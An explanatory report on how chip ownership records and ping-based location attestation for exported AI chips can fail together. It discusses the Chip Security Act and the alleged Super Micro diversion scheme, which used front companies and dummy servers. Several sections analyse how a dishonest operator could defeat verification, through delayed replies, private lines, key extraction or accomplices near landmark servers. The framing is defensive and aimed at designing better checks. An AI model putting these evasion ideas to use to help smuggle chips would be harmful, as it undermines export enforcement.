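# How Chip Ownership Records and Location Attestation Can Fail Together

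## What the two records say about a chip, and what a shared failure is

AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, and a big data center holds tens of thousands of them. The United States restricts their export, above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a license, who may receive them and on what terms. The US government still lets Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, sell its H200 chips to China case by case, while Congress is close to barring sales of the newer Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

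A buyer in Malaysia may be able to order servers that a buyer in Shenzhen cannot, and nothing about a server stops its new owner from shipping it elsewhere. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Regulators want one record for the place and another for the user. An ownership record is a filing or registry entry that identifies who holds a chip, made at sale or at each later transfer. A location attestation is evidence of where a chip is, tied to the chip by a cryptographic reply that only that chip should be able to give. Each record is meant to expose errors in the other. If a company ships its chips to China but still lists them in Malaysia, the location check should fail.

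The diversion of chips is no longer in dispute. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The number of chips is much less clear. The best-known public estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. That estimate is now two years old. Nobody keeps a count of successful smuggling, so any estimate has to start from the cases that came to light.

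The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that he was worried about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Neither record covers remote access. If a Chinese developer rents time on chips in Singapore or Thailand over the internet, the owner on file can be the true owner and the chips can be where they should be.

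### Who writes the ownership record

Nvidia designs a processor, a contract manufacturer makes it, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo mounts it in a server. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder, and others buy through a distributor and a reseller. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe the resellers as numerous smaller firms all over the world. The last company in the chain is the operator, which runs the data center where the chip is installed. The operator may own the chip or may only house it for someone else.

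Selling and shipping a chip produces a series of documents. The seller writes the contract and the commercial invoice. The buyer writes the purchase order and an end-user statement, which declares who will use the goods and for what. If the sale needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS and lists quantities and end users. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details through the Automated Export System, a government database open to BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service but not to the public. The airline or shipping line issues a waybill or bill of lading. The warehouse or data center that receives the shipment writes a receiving report and may keep an inventory log.

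Private parties to the deal, or firms they hired, supply nearly all the facts in these papers. BIS grants the license, but it relies on facts the applicant provides. The buyer or owner named in the record may therefore be a front company, which someone else controls or uses to receive the benefit. An invoice need not name the beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately controls or profits from the asset.

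The record also becomes less informative over time. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has a running total of what exporters shipped and to whom, not a list of what is in a given building today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but data centers that BIS has approved in advance under its Validated End User program must keep them and report twice a year. The Automated Export System covers exports from the United States, so it has no entry for a server that a factory in Taiwan sends straight to Malaysia.

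Resale weakens the record further. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. A company that sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions, and it may not deliberately keep itself ignorant. Foreign resellers remain liable under US law, but inspecting their books usually requires a foreign government's help. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export papers as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against actors of low to moderate sophistication. They suggest that BIS could build a registry, a central database of each chip's identity and its declared owner and site.

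Visits could fill some of these gaps, but BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The same authors think even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. This is why there is interest in evidence that a chip can supply remotely.

### How a chip's reply limits its distance

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sorts the ways to locate a machine into three families. A device can work out its own position from satellite signals, as a phone does with GPS, to within 3 to 100 meters. It can report which cell towers or wifi routers it detects, which locates it to within 50 to 500 meters in cities. Or a distant server can time how long the device takes to answer, which locates it only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers. The study still favors timing,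 because the other two families depend on signals and reports that a motivated owner can falsify. Faking GPS can cost as little as about $200, and satellite reception inside a data center is poor anyway. Timing relies on a physical limit, since no signal can travel faster than light.

A ping-based location check is a location attestation of this third kind. It needs two things. One is a device key, the secret number stored in a chip with which it signs replies and so proves its identity. The other is a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place that sends the timed challenges. The exchange runs like this:

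1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number that it has never used before, and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends the signed reply back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Because the number was new, a recording of some earlier reply will not pass.
4. The server subtracts the time the chip needed to compute the signature and converts the rest into a distance.

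Details vary. In some designs the chip opens the exchange, and Avellar and Grunewald imagine BIS asking the exporter or end user to start it from time to time. The arithmetic is the same:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. It gives a maximum distance because delays can only add to the measured time. Bent cables, router queues and detours all make a chip look farther away than it is.

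Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, with processing time already subtracted. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the signal traveled at most 1,200 kilometers, and the chip is within 600 kilometers. In ordinary glass fiber, light moves at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 400 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, and a round trip of 5,000 kilometers takes at least about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so whatever answered was not in Shenzhen.

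The chip could have been in Singapore, though, which is only about 300 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur and lies inside both limits. This kind of check is good at excluding a distant country but poor at confirming a particular building. More landmark servers help, because each server's measurement limits the chip to a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

The result also depends on what the verifier assumes about signal speed and processing time. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit at light speed is 3,000 kilometers, and Shenzhen is possible. At fiber speed the limit is 2,000 kilometers, which excludes Shenzhen, but only if the whole route is ordinary fiber. The light-speed limit needs no such assumption, so it is safer for enforcement. Each millisecond the verifier subtracts for processing reduces the light-speed limit by 150 kilometers, so subtracting too much may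 exclude the chip's true position. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

Strictly speaking, the limit applies to whatever holds the device key. If the key has never left the chip, that is the chip.

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own location software. Cost is not a major obstacle, although estimates differ. IAPS expected a basic software scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a similar sum for the chip software alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of landmark servers. A more serious limitation is that the check misses diversion in transit, because a chip in a crate has no power or network connection and the check cannot start until someone has installed the chip in a data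 center.

The ownership papers are most detailed around the first sale and become less detailed after that, while the location pings begin only after installation. The two records overlap at the data center, where the operator writes the inventory log and runs the network through which the chip responds to pings.

### One cause, two wrong records

Reliability engineers call the failure of two or more safeguards from one shared cause a common-cause failure. In a standard physical example, a single tsunami in March 2011 knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant had several generators so that losing one would not matter, but their number was a poor measure of its safety because the same water could reach most of them.

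A shared failure is different from a gap in only one record. A server waiting in a warehouse cannot answer a ping, but the shipping papers still list it. Or a reseller passes chips to a new owner in the same city without telling anyone, so the ownership record goes out of date while the location check still works. In both cases the other record is still useful, even if it doesn't contain the missing information.

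Independent errors are a different case. Suppose a clerk types the wrong serial number into an export filing and, in another country, a technician enters the wrong coordinates for a landmark server. Both records of the same chip may now be wrong, but unrelated errors rarely produce records that agree, so someone who compares them will probably find a mismatch and look into it.

When the failures have a common cause, one event or one party makes both records wrong, and the records may well still agree. An operator that has moved its chips has the same reason to keep them in the inventory log and to want the location check to pass. If it manages both, the records will match, but their agreement is no evidence that either is true. An honest mistake can also affect both. If a registry lists the wrong site for a chip and the verifier takes the expected location from that entry, a single clerical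 error corrupts both the record and the standard against which the verifier judges the ping.

The table lists the tasks side by side to make the shared parties easier to spot. It assumes that the chipmaker runs the landmark servers, as Avellar and Grunewald describe.

| Task | Ownership record | Location attestation | Party that can appear in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the facts | Sellers, the declared buyer, the operator | The chip, using a device key from the chipmaker | The chipmaker, when it is also the seller |
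| Carries them | Exporter, freight forwarder, shipping line | The operator's network, then outside networks | The operator, when it also sends in inventory reports |
| Stores them | Exporter, government filing systems, possibly a registry | The chipmaker's landmark servers, possibly a registry | The chipmaker; the registry |
| Checks them | Exporter's compliance staff, an auditor, BIS | The chipmaker's servers for timing; BIS or an auditor for the match with the declared site | The chipmaker, BIS or the auditor |

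A front company has no row of its own, but it can appear in the left column as the declared buyer and in the right column as the end user that BIS asks to start a ping.

For each shared party in the last column, some assumption has to fail before both records go wrong together, and how likely that is varies greatly between parties. The operator, for example, carries the chip's reply but cannot sign one itself if the key is safe inside the chip.

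### What the Chip Security Act would require

US law does not yet require location checks on exported chips in general, but the Chip Security Act would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include the act. The House passed its own defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, while the Senate's was stalled.

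Scott approved the chip measures on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that he had never before signaled support for the chip bills. According to Faisal, his was the last signature needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense package. As of December 5, 2026, the Act is close to passage but is not law. On December 4 the negotiators had not yet released the text of the package, and both chambers still have to vote on it.

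The final wording may therefore differ from the version that Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan submitted to the House in June. That text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. It lists four kinds that Commerce could accept. The first is periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination. The second is periodic attestations that no chips are missing, from a U.S.-headquartered company, a subsidiary of one, or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce judges reliable. The third is ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server. The fourth is any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

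Rehman observes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that these are alternatives and that Commerce chooses among them. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the "or" in the list supports this reading. The list does not require Commerce to demand two mechanisms that depend on different parties. Under the second kind, the American company that signs the attestation must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. The operator is best placed to certify this, so one company could house the chips, count them and attest to the count.

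Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, so a first ping requirement would most likely use keys that chipmakers already build in. Commerce would have 270 days from enactment to propose rules and a year to put the requirement into force. The deadline for the requirement would fall in late 2027 if the bill passes this month. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days.

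The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. By June the wording had changed to "may include". Commerce is also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip with its location and current end user, and to make designers, sellers and exporters supply the information. If it keeps that record, a single government entry would hold both the chip's owner and its location.

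## The Super Micro case: false papers and staged servers

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected to Super Micro Computer, a California server builder also known as Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Prosecutors accuse the three of conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China without a license, and of hiding this from Super Micro's compliance staff and the US government.

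Much of the story is still allegation. Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw denies the charges, Chang has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

### Orders, papers and shipments

The Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the buyer only as "Company-1", a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use, while working with brokers who had customers in China. Super Micro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China.

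Super Micro had to approve each order internally. Prosecutors allege that, to get this approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. If so, Company-1 was a front company and the ownership record was wrong from the first sale.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. It started as a much smaller customer, though its fiscal 2024 purchases of $99.7 million already made it Super Micro's 11th-largest (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*). At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The shipments were probably rushed because new US export restrictions were due to start on May 13. The indictment quotes messages in which Liaw urged a Company-1 executive to get orders out before that date.

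The growth attracted attention inside Super Micro, and its compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary that cites the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data center space for everything it was buying.

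On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to license more sales of this kind. It announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. BIS would still depend on the applicant to name the end user.

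### What the inspectors saw

Super Micro's compliance team began an audit of Company-1 in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, also a Super Micro employee, to carry it out.

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers were in China, and Sun and Chang had filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working copies in Super Micro boxes. The Department of Justice says there were thousands of these replicas. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, being entertained at Company-1's expense. Sun reported afterwards that the count had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied "That's spectacular!" and continued placing orders days later.

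In December 2025, BIS sent its own officer to check that the servers were at the location listed in the papers. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for the visit and put serial-number labels on them, while surveillance cameras recorded the work. Sun then answered the officer's questions, posing as an employee of Company-1's law firm. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim the officer was convinced. The indictment came three months later.

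### The plea, the denial and the dates

Sun first pleaded not guilty. On October 8, 2026, he changed his plea and admitted four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives that date. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November 12, but the plea itself was already in the news on October 10, so it cannot have taken place in November.

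*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors. He must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His admission makes the account of the staged servers much more credible, since he allegedly did the staging. But it covers his own conduct and does not settle what Liaw knew or ordered.

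Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026. The judge first set his trial for November 2, according to Tom's Hardware. In June the trial moved to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena and argued that the company's answers could help the defense. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, and Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, both give the March date. EconoTimes reported on December 1 that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. The May date could reflect a further postponement, a separate hearing or a mistake, so March is the better-supported trial date.

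The company presents itself as a victim. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. The investigation also found that the compliance staff had acted in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with the "friendly" auditor unless that person was not part of the compliance staff. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies, but gave no details. A board inquiry in 2024 had looked at 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone was evading export controls, although Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was running at the time.

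### One group behind the papers and the view

The evidence of location was whatever people could see in a warehouse. Nobody asked the chips for a signed reply, so the case is not a test of location attestation, but the same cause of failure matters there too. If the allegations are true, the people who named Company-1 as the end user also chose what stood in the warehouse and who would answer questions about it. An auditor who compared the list with the warehouse's contents would have found that they matched, because the same group had prepared both.

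The auditors in August came from the seller, where two of the defendants worked, so it is not very surprising that the defendants could influence the audit. The December visit is more worrying because the BIS officer worked for neither Super Micro nor Company-1. An inspector's independence does little good if the party under inspection supplies everything the inspector examines, and this officer went to a warehouse that Company-1 rented, looked at boxes that Sun had allegedly prepared, and questioned Sun.

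Insiders at the seller also weakened its compliance checks. In *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026), David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, said that the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. That seems too harsh on the compliance staff. They had placed holds and ordered audits, so at least some of them had doubts, but more senior colleagues allegedly got around them. Better detection would not have helped much if a board member could get a hold lifted.

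A company outside the sale may do better at checking an order. In another prosecution, the Department of Justice describes an October 2023 order for servers that were supposedly going to Thailand. The company that made the chips for 600 of them had a commercial interest in the sale, but it reviewed the order itself instead of simply accepting the papers that the server builder had. It could not verify the Thai end user, and the purchase was never completed. The buyer later signed a certificate naming a second Thai company as the end user of another 500 servers, and that deal failed too.

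Chipmakers can also have insiders. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over Super Micro servers bound for China (The Korea Times, *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*, 2026). They allege that 74 servers reached China, and officials stopped another 56 at the border. Besides the Nvidia worker, the accused include a project manager at Chief Telecom, a company that rents out data center space, according to Focus Taiwan. Smuggling is tempting because servers of this type have sold in China for about twice their US price (The Next Web, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). The charges concern forged documents, breach of trust and embezzlement, not device keys, but a location check relies on both the chipmaker and the data center company.

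### Serial numbers and signed replies

Inspectors usually identify a server by its serial number, which isn't secret and appears on the machine, its box and the shipping papers. Matching a label to a number on a list shows only that the label is there. The inspector has to assume that it is still on its original machine. In the Super Micro case, that assumption was allegedly wrong for a whole warehouse of servers at a time. Even a genuine label identifies only the server's case, so it can't show which processors are inside.

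Avellar and Grunewald discuss the case and recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works and whether the labels show signs of tampering. They also suggest a stronger procedure, in which inspectors use serial numbers only as a first screen and rely on a cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip for confirmation.

A replica would fail that test because it has no device key. The test would have needed no new hardware, but the auditor would have needed a way to verify the signatures, a list of the expected chips, and permission to switch machines on. The list should come from the chipmaker, since an insider could also alter the server builder's own list of which chips went into which server.

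The auditor would not have to test all 2,107 units. Suppose a share *g* of the servers is genuine and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. The chance that every one is genuine, and the fraud goes unnoticed, is about

*gⁿ*

If half the servers are replicas, seven picked at random will all be genuine less than 1 percent of the time. To have an even chance of passing ten random picks, someone could divert only about 7 percent of the servers. If nearly everything on the floor in August 2025 was a replica, as the allegations suggest, a single request would probably have been enough to find one.

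The calculation holds only if the auditor chooses which machines to check. If the host chooses, a handful of genuine machines can stand in for thousands. The auditor must also know that the reply comes from the machine in the room and not from a genuine chip in another country, so verifiers also want timing checks on running chips.

Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce settle for on-site audits or inventories. The August 2025 audit was an on-site inventory by an American company, and an audit like it might satisfy Commerce's rules unless they require more than a count of labeled boxes.

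### Servers in storage

The replicas were in boxes in warehouses, where even real servers could not have answered a ping. If regulators had relied on a remote location check in 2025, Company-1's servers would have sent no replies rather than failed the check. The verifier could not have distinguished a server in storage in Southeast Asia from one in China whose new owner had kept it from answering.

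To tell the two apart, the verifier would have had to ask Company-1 why the chips weren't replying, and Company-1 would have said they were in storage. The verifier could then have checked the shipping papers and warehouse inventory, but the defendants and Company-1 could falsify both. A location attestation is therefore independent of the paperwork while the chip is replying, provided the key is safe and the verifier controls the test. Once the chip stops replying, the verifier must again rely on what the holder says.

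A server's failure to reply can still be useful evidence when the holder's documents imply that it should be running. Company-1 allegedly used false leases to show that it had data center space for its servers. If the leases had been real, the servers should at some point have been running there and able to reply. If they stayed in boxes, a verifier could reasonably ask what the space was for. Servers from the spring 2025 shipments would have been in storage for about seven months by the December inspection, a long time to leave such expensive equipment idle.

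A deadline would make this a rule. Each chip would have to send a signed reply within, say, 90 days of delivery, and a missed deadline would count against the holder regardless of the paperwork. Some honest buyers would miss it because servers can arrive before a building has power or cooling. They could get an extension by letting an auditor choose a few boxes in the warehouse and have those servers unpacked and switched on. The warehouse could probably run one AI server for this test, even if it could never run 2,107.

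## Location pings through a network the operator controls

A running server can answer a ping, but the landmark's challenge and the chip's reply both pass through the operator's equipment. The operator, which may also file the inventory report, runs the building's switches and chooses its internet line. The operator may also be able to turn off the ping software. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, describes that software as under the chip owner's control.

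The design that engineers tried on Nvidia's H100 chips is the ordinary one, in which the chip signs a random number and a landmark server times the reply. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the landmarks in that demonstration ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. So the chips are capable of it. What a reply proves when the operator would prefer a wrong answer is a separate matter, and it depends on four assumptions:

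1. Only the chip holds its device key.
2. Each landmark server is genuine and stands where the verifier believes it does.
3. No signal travels faster than the speed in the verifier's formula.
4. The chip cannot compute its reply faster than the verifier allows for.

### How much of this the operator can affect

A location check depends most on the security of the key that proves the chip's identity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building compliance hardware into AI chips, notes that the check needs nothing from a chip except reliable proof of its identity, and that better physical protection of the key would make the result much more trustworthy. The H100's key belongs to Nvidia's confidential-computing system, which shields a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*,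 point out that Nvidia did not design this system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access, which the operator always has. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against well-resourced tampering among the problems that still need work.

A landmark can be wrong without anyone attacking it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, located a rented Nvidia B200 using 169 public measurement probes. One probe was registered far from the machine but reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible over that distance. They discarded the reading because the other 168 were consistent with one another. A verifier with only two landmarks near a site could not tell which was wrong if they disagreed. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024)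 proposes a method that tolerates a large fraction of dishonest participants, but it too needs enough honest ones.

IAPS recommends connecting landmarks directly inside data centers, because every router along the way adds delay and makes the location estimate less accurate. But if the landmark is in the data center under inspection, the operator can reach it as easily as they can reach the chip. A landmark in a competitor's building across town would be slightly less precise but much more useful, because the operator couldn't access it as easily.

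The operator can bring its traffic closer to the speed of light by using a direct private line, which may be faster than the usual internet route. A verifier who assumes typical internet speeds is therefore trusting the operator to have a typical connection.

Variation in processing time can make the distance measurement too imprecise to use. Tee and Happel want to replace the key with a fingerprint, a pattern in the chip's behavior that comes from tiny manufacturing differences. In a test on 24 H200 chips, their method matched 98.8 percent of single readings to the right chip, and all of them when they used the better of two readings. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that time varied by only 1 percent, the 29 milliseconds of uncertainty would correspond to more than 4,000 kilometers, well over the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel warn that an inconsistent running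 time could hide a move. At its present speed, the fingerprint may be no use for locating a chip, even if it identifies the chip very well.

### Why delay works in only one direction

Let *d* be the chip's true distance from the landmark. The time on the landmark's clock is the sum of travel, processing and waiting:

measured time = 2*d* ÷ *v* + *p* + *w*

Here *v* is the speed at which the signal covers the straight-line distance, *p* is the chip's processing time, and *w* is any holdup along the way, whether from a busy router or from an operator that sits on the reply. The distance formula then gives

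limit = *c* × (measured time − *p*₀) ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *p*₀ is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly compute its reply. Since *v* is never more than *c*, *p* is never less than *p*₀ and *w* is never less than zero, the limit is never less than *d*. Every error makes it larger. An operator that controls the entire network can make *w* as big as it likes, but it can't make it negative.

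Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because a host can add delay but cannot remove it. A near reading, such as the 4-millisecond reply to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur, is therefore strong evidence even if the verifier doesn't trust the operator's network or its inventory report. A far reading is ambiguous, because the host may be far away or may have delayed its reply.

A landmark in Shenzhen would therefore do little to show that chips are not in Shenzhen, because an operator could make a nearby chip seem distant by delaying its replies. The useful landmarks are in permitted countries, close to the declared sites, where an honest operator has good reason to let the chip answer quickly.

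The verifier loses this advantage if it uses the times to estimate the chip's position instead of setting limits on it. Estimation methods take a longer time to mean a greater distance and look for the point that fits best, so an operator that can add delay can shift the estimate. *BFT-PoLoc* similarly criticizes traditional delay-based methods for concentrating on reducing noise and being very vulnerable to participants who deliberately break the rules.

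Ordinary congestion is easier to deal with. Each limit is valid by itself, so the verifier can ping a chip a hundred times and keep the shortest result. Because congestion comes and goes, some replies will probably get through quickly. Repeating the ping doesn't help if the route is always slow. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

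### Landmark density and false alarms

IAPS proposes a strict time limit for replies to a ping. If a reply takes longer, the verifier cannot rule out that the chip is in a forbidden place. Honest operators will sometimes miss the limit too.

IAPS gives an example with a landmark in Osaka. A signal between the landmark and a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way on average, which at fiber speed puts the chip within 933 kilometers of Osaka and therefore outside China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometers, so the chip could be in China and the case deserves a closer look. The example works only if the signal is assumed to travel at fiber speed. At the speed of light, the limit for the Tokyo chip is about 1,400 kilometers, and Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, so an honest operator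 in Tokyo could not use the ping to show that its chip is outside China.

IAPS ran into this problem when it experimented with real ping times. It thought that at the speed of light perhaps more than half of honest checks would fail to confirm an allowed location. There is a simple condition for success. An honest chip can clear itself if its distance from the landmark is less than

*b* × *v* ÷ *s*

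where *b* is the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory, *v* is the speed the network really achieves, and *s* is the speed the verifier assumes. The signal between Osaka and Tokyo covers about 400 kilometers in 4.665 milliseconds, or roughly 85 kilometers per millisecond. The nearest corner of China is a little under 1,000 kilometers from Osaka. On connections of that quality, the Osaka landmark can clear chips up to about 270 kilometers away if the verifier assumes the speed of light, and about 410 kilometers if it assumes fiber speed. Tokyo passes by a few kilometers in one case and fails badly in the other. A landmark in Tokyo would remove the problem without any need to relax the assumption about speed.

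The measurements by Alpay and Alpay give some idea of how much density helps. In one run, 30 reference points responded and the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometers. This ruled out New York and Singapore as locations for a machine in Sofia, but not Reykjavik. One probe was close enough to the B200 to give a limit of 79 kilometers. Together, the probes placed it within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 false locations. For an older V100, the nearest honest probe was farther away and gave a limit of 298 kilometers. All these figures assume that signals travel at fiber speed, and would be 50% larger at the speed of light.

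Estimates of how many landmarks the world needs vary, partly because the landmarks would serve different purposes. IAPS estimated that several dozen at most would be enough to show that chips are outside forbidden countries. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers near the main data centers, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. CAIS Action Fund says that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. Light travels that distance and back in about half a millisecond, so this precision is realistic only where a landmark is in the same metropolitan area. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that well-protected chips could act as landmarks for one another. They would have to belong to different operators.

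False alarms do not weaken near readings, but they can make far readings almost worthless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 declared sites have secretly moved their chips abroad, and that all 10 miss the time limit. If half of the 990 honest sites also miss it, the verifier has 505 suspicious sites, and only about one in 50 has moved its chips. BIS could not investigate them all, and its staff would soon get used to hearing bad connections given as the explanation. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, there would be about 60 suspicious sites, and one in six would be a real case, which inspectors could handle.

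### An accomplice near the landmark

The time limit applies to whatever produces the reply, which may not be the chip. Computer scientists have studied this problem for contactless payment and access cards. Rasmussen, Singelée and colleagues survey distance-bounding protocols, which let a verifier check both a device's identity and whether it is nearby.

In the collusion problem, known as terrorist fraud, a dishonest prover (the party under test) is too far away to pass the test and helps an accomplice who is near the verifier. *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding* (2026) gives a formal definition, in which the accomplice tries to convince the verifier during the timed part of the exchange. The definition has to exclude the trivial case where the prover hands over its secret key, which would let the accomplice pass this test and all later ones. Vaudenay's *On Modeling Terrorist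 Frauds* therefore describes a prover who colludes without leaking his credentials.

AI chips are an unusual case because the operator may want to cheat, but only the chip has the key, and the chip does what its designers built it to do. If the key can't leave the chip, the operator can't give it to an accomplice. Anyone who answers from near the landmark must first wait for the distant chip to sign the new random number, which adds to the measured time. If the key has left the chip, timing doesn't help, because the accomplice can sign as well as the chip can.

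Real terrorist fraud falls between these two cases. For a chip, it would require a design flaw that let the chip release something less than the key but still enough to answer a challenge quickly. Designers therefore need to keep the whole timed reply inside the chip, even if sharing the work with the rest of the server would be faster. Kilinç and Vaudenay (2018) analyze the corresponding situation for cards, where the prover holds hardware that it cannot tamper with, and give a single security definition covering all the threats to distance bounding.

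Alpay and Alpay try to tie the reply to the chip without a key. They measure small differences in memory timing across the processor and argue that a stand-in could not reproduce the pattern. In their scheme, the network locates the machine and the pattern identifies it. But in the B200 test, the probes timed an open network port on the host, while a separate program measured the GPU. The certificate joins the two measurements with a hash, a short digest that exposes any later change to the data. An accomplice could exploit this because a hash can't show that the port and the GPU were in the same place.

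### What the 2009 theorem rules out

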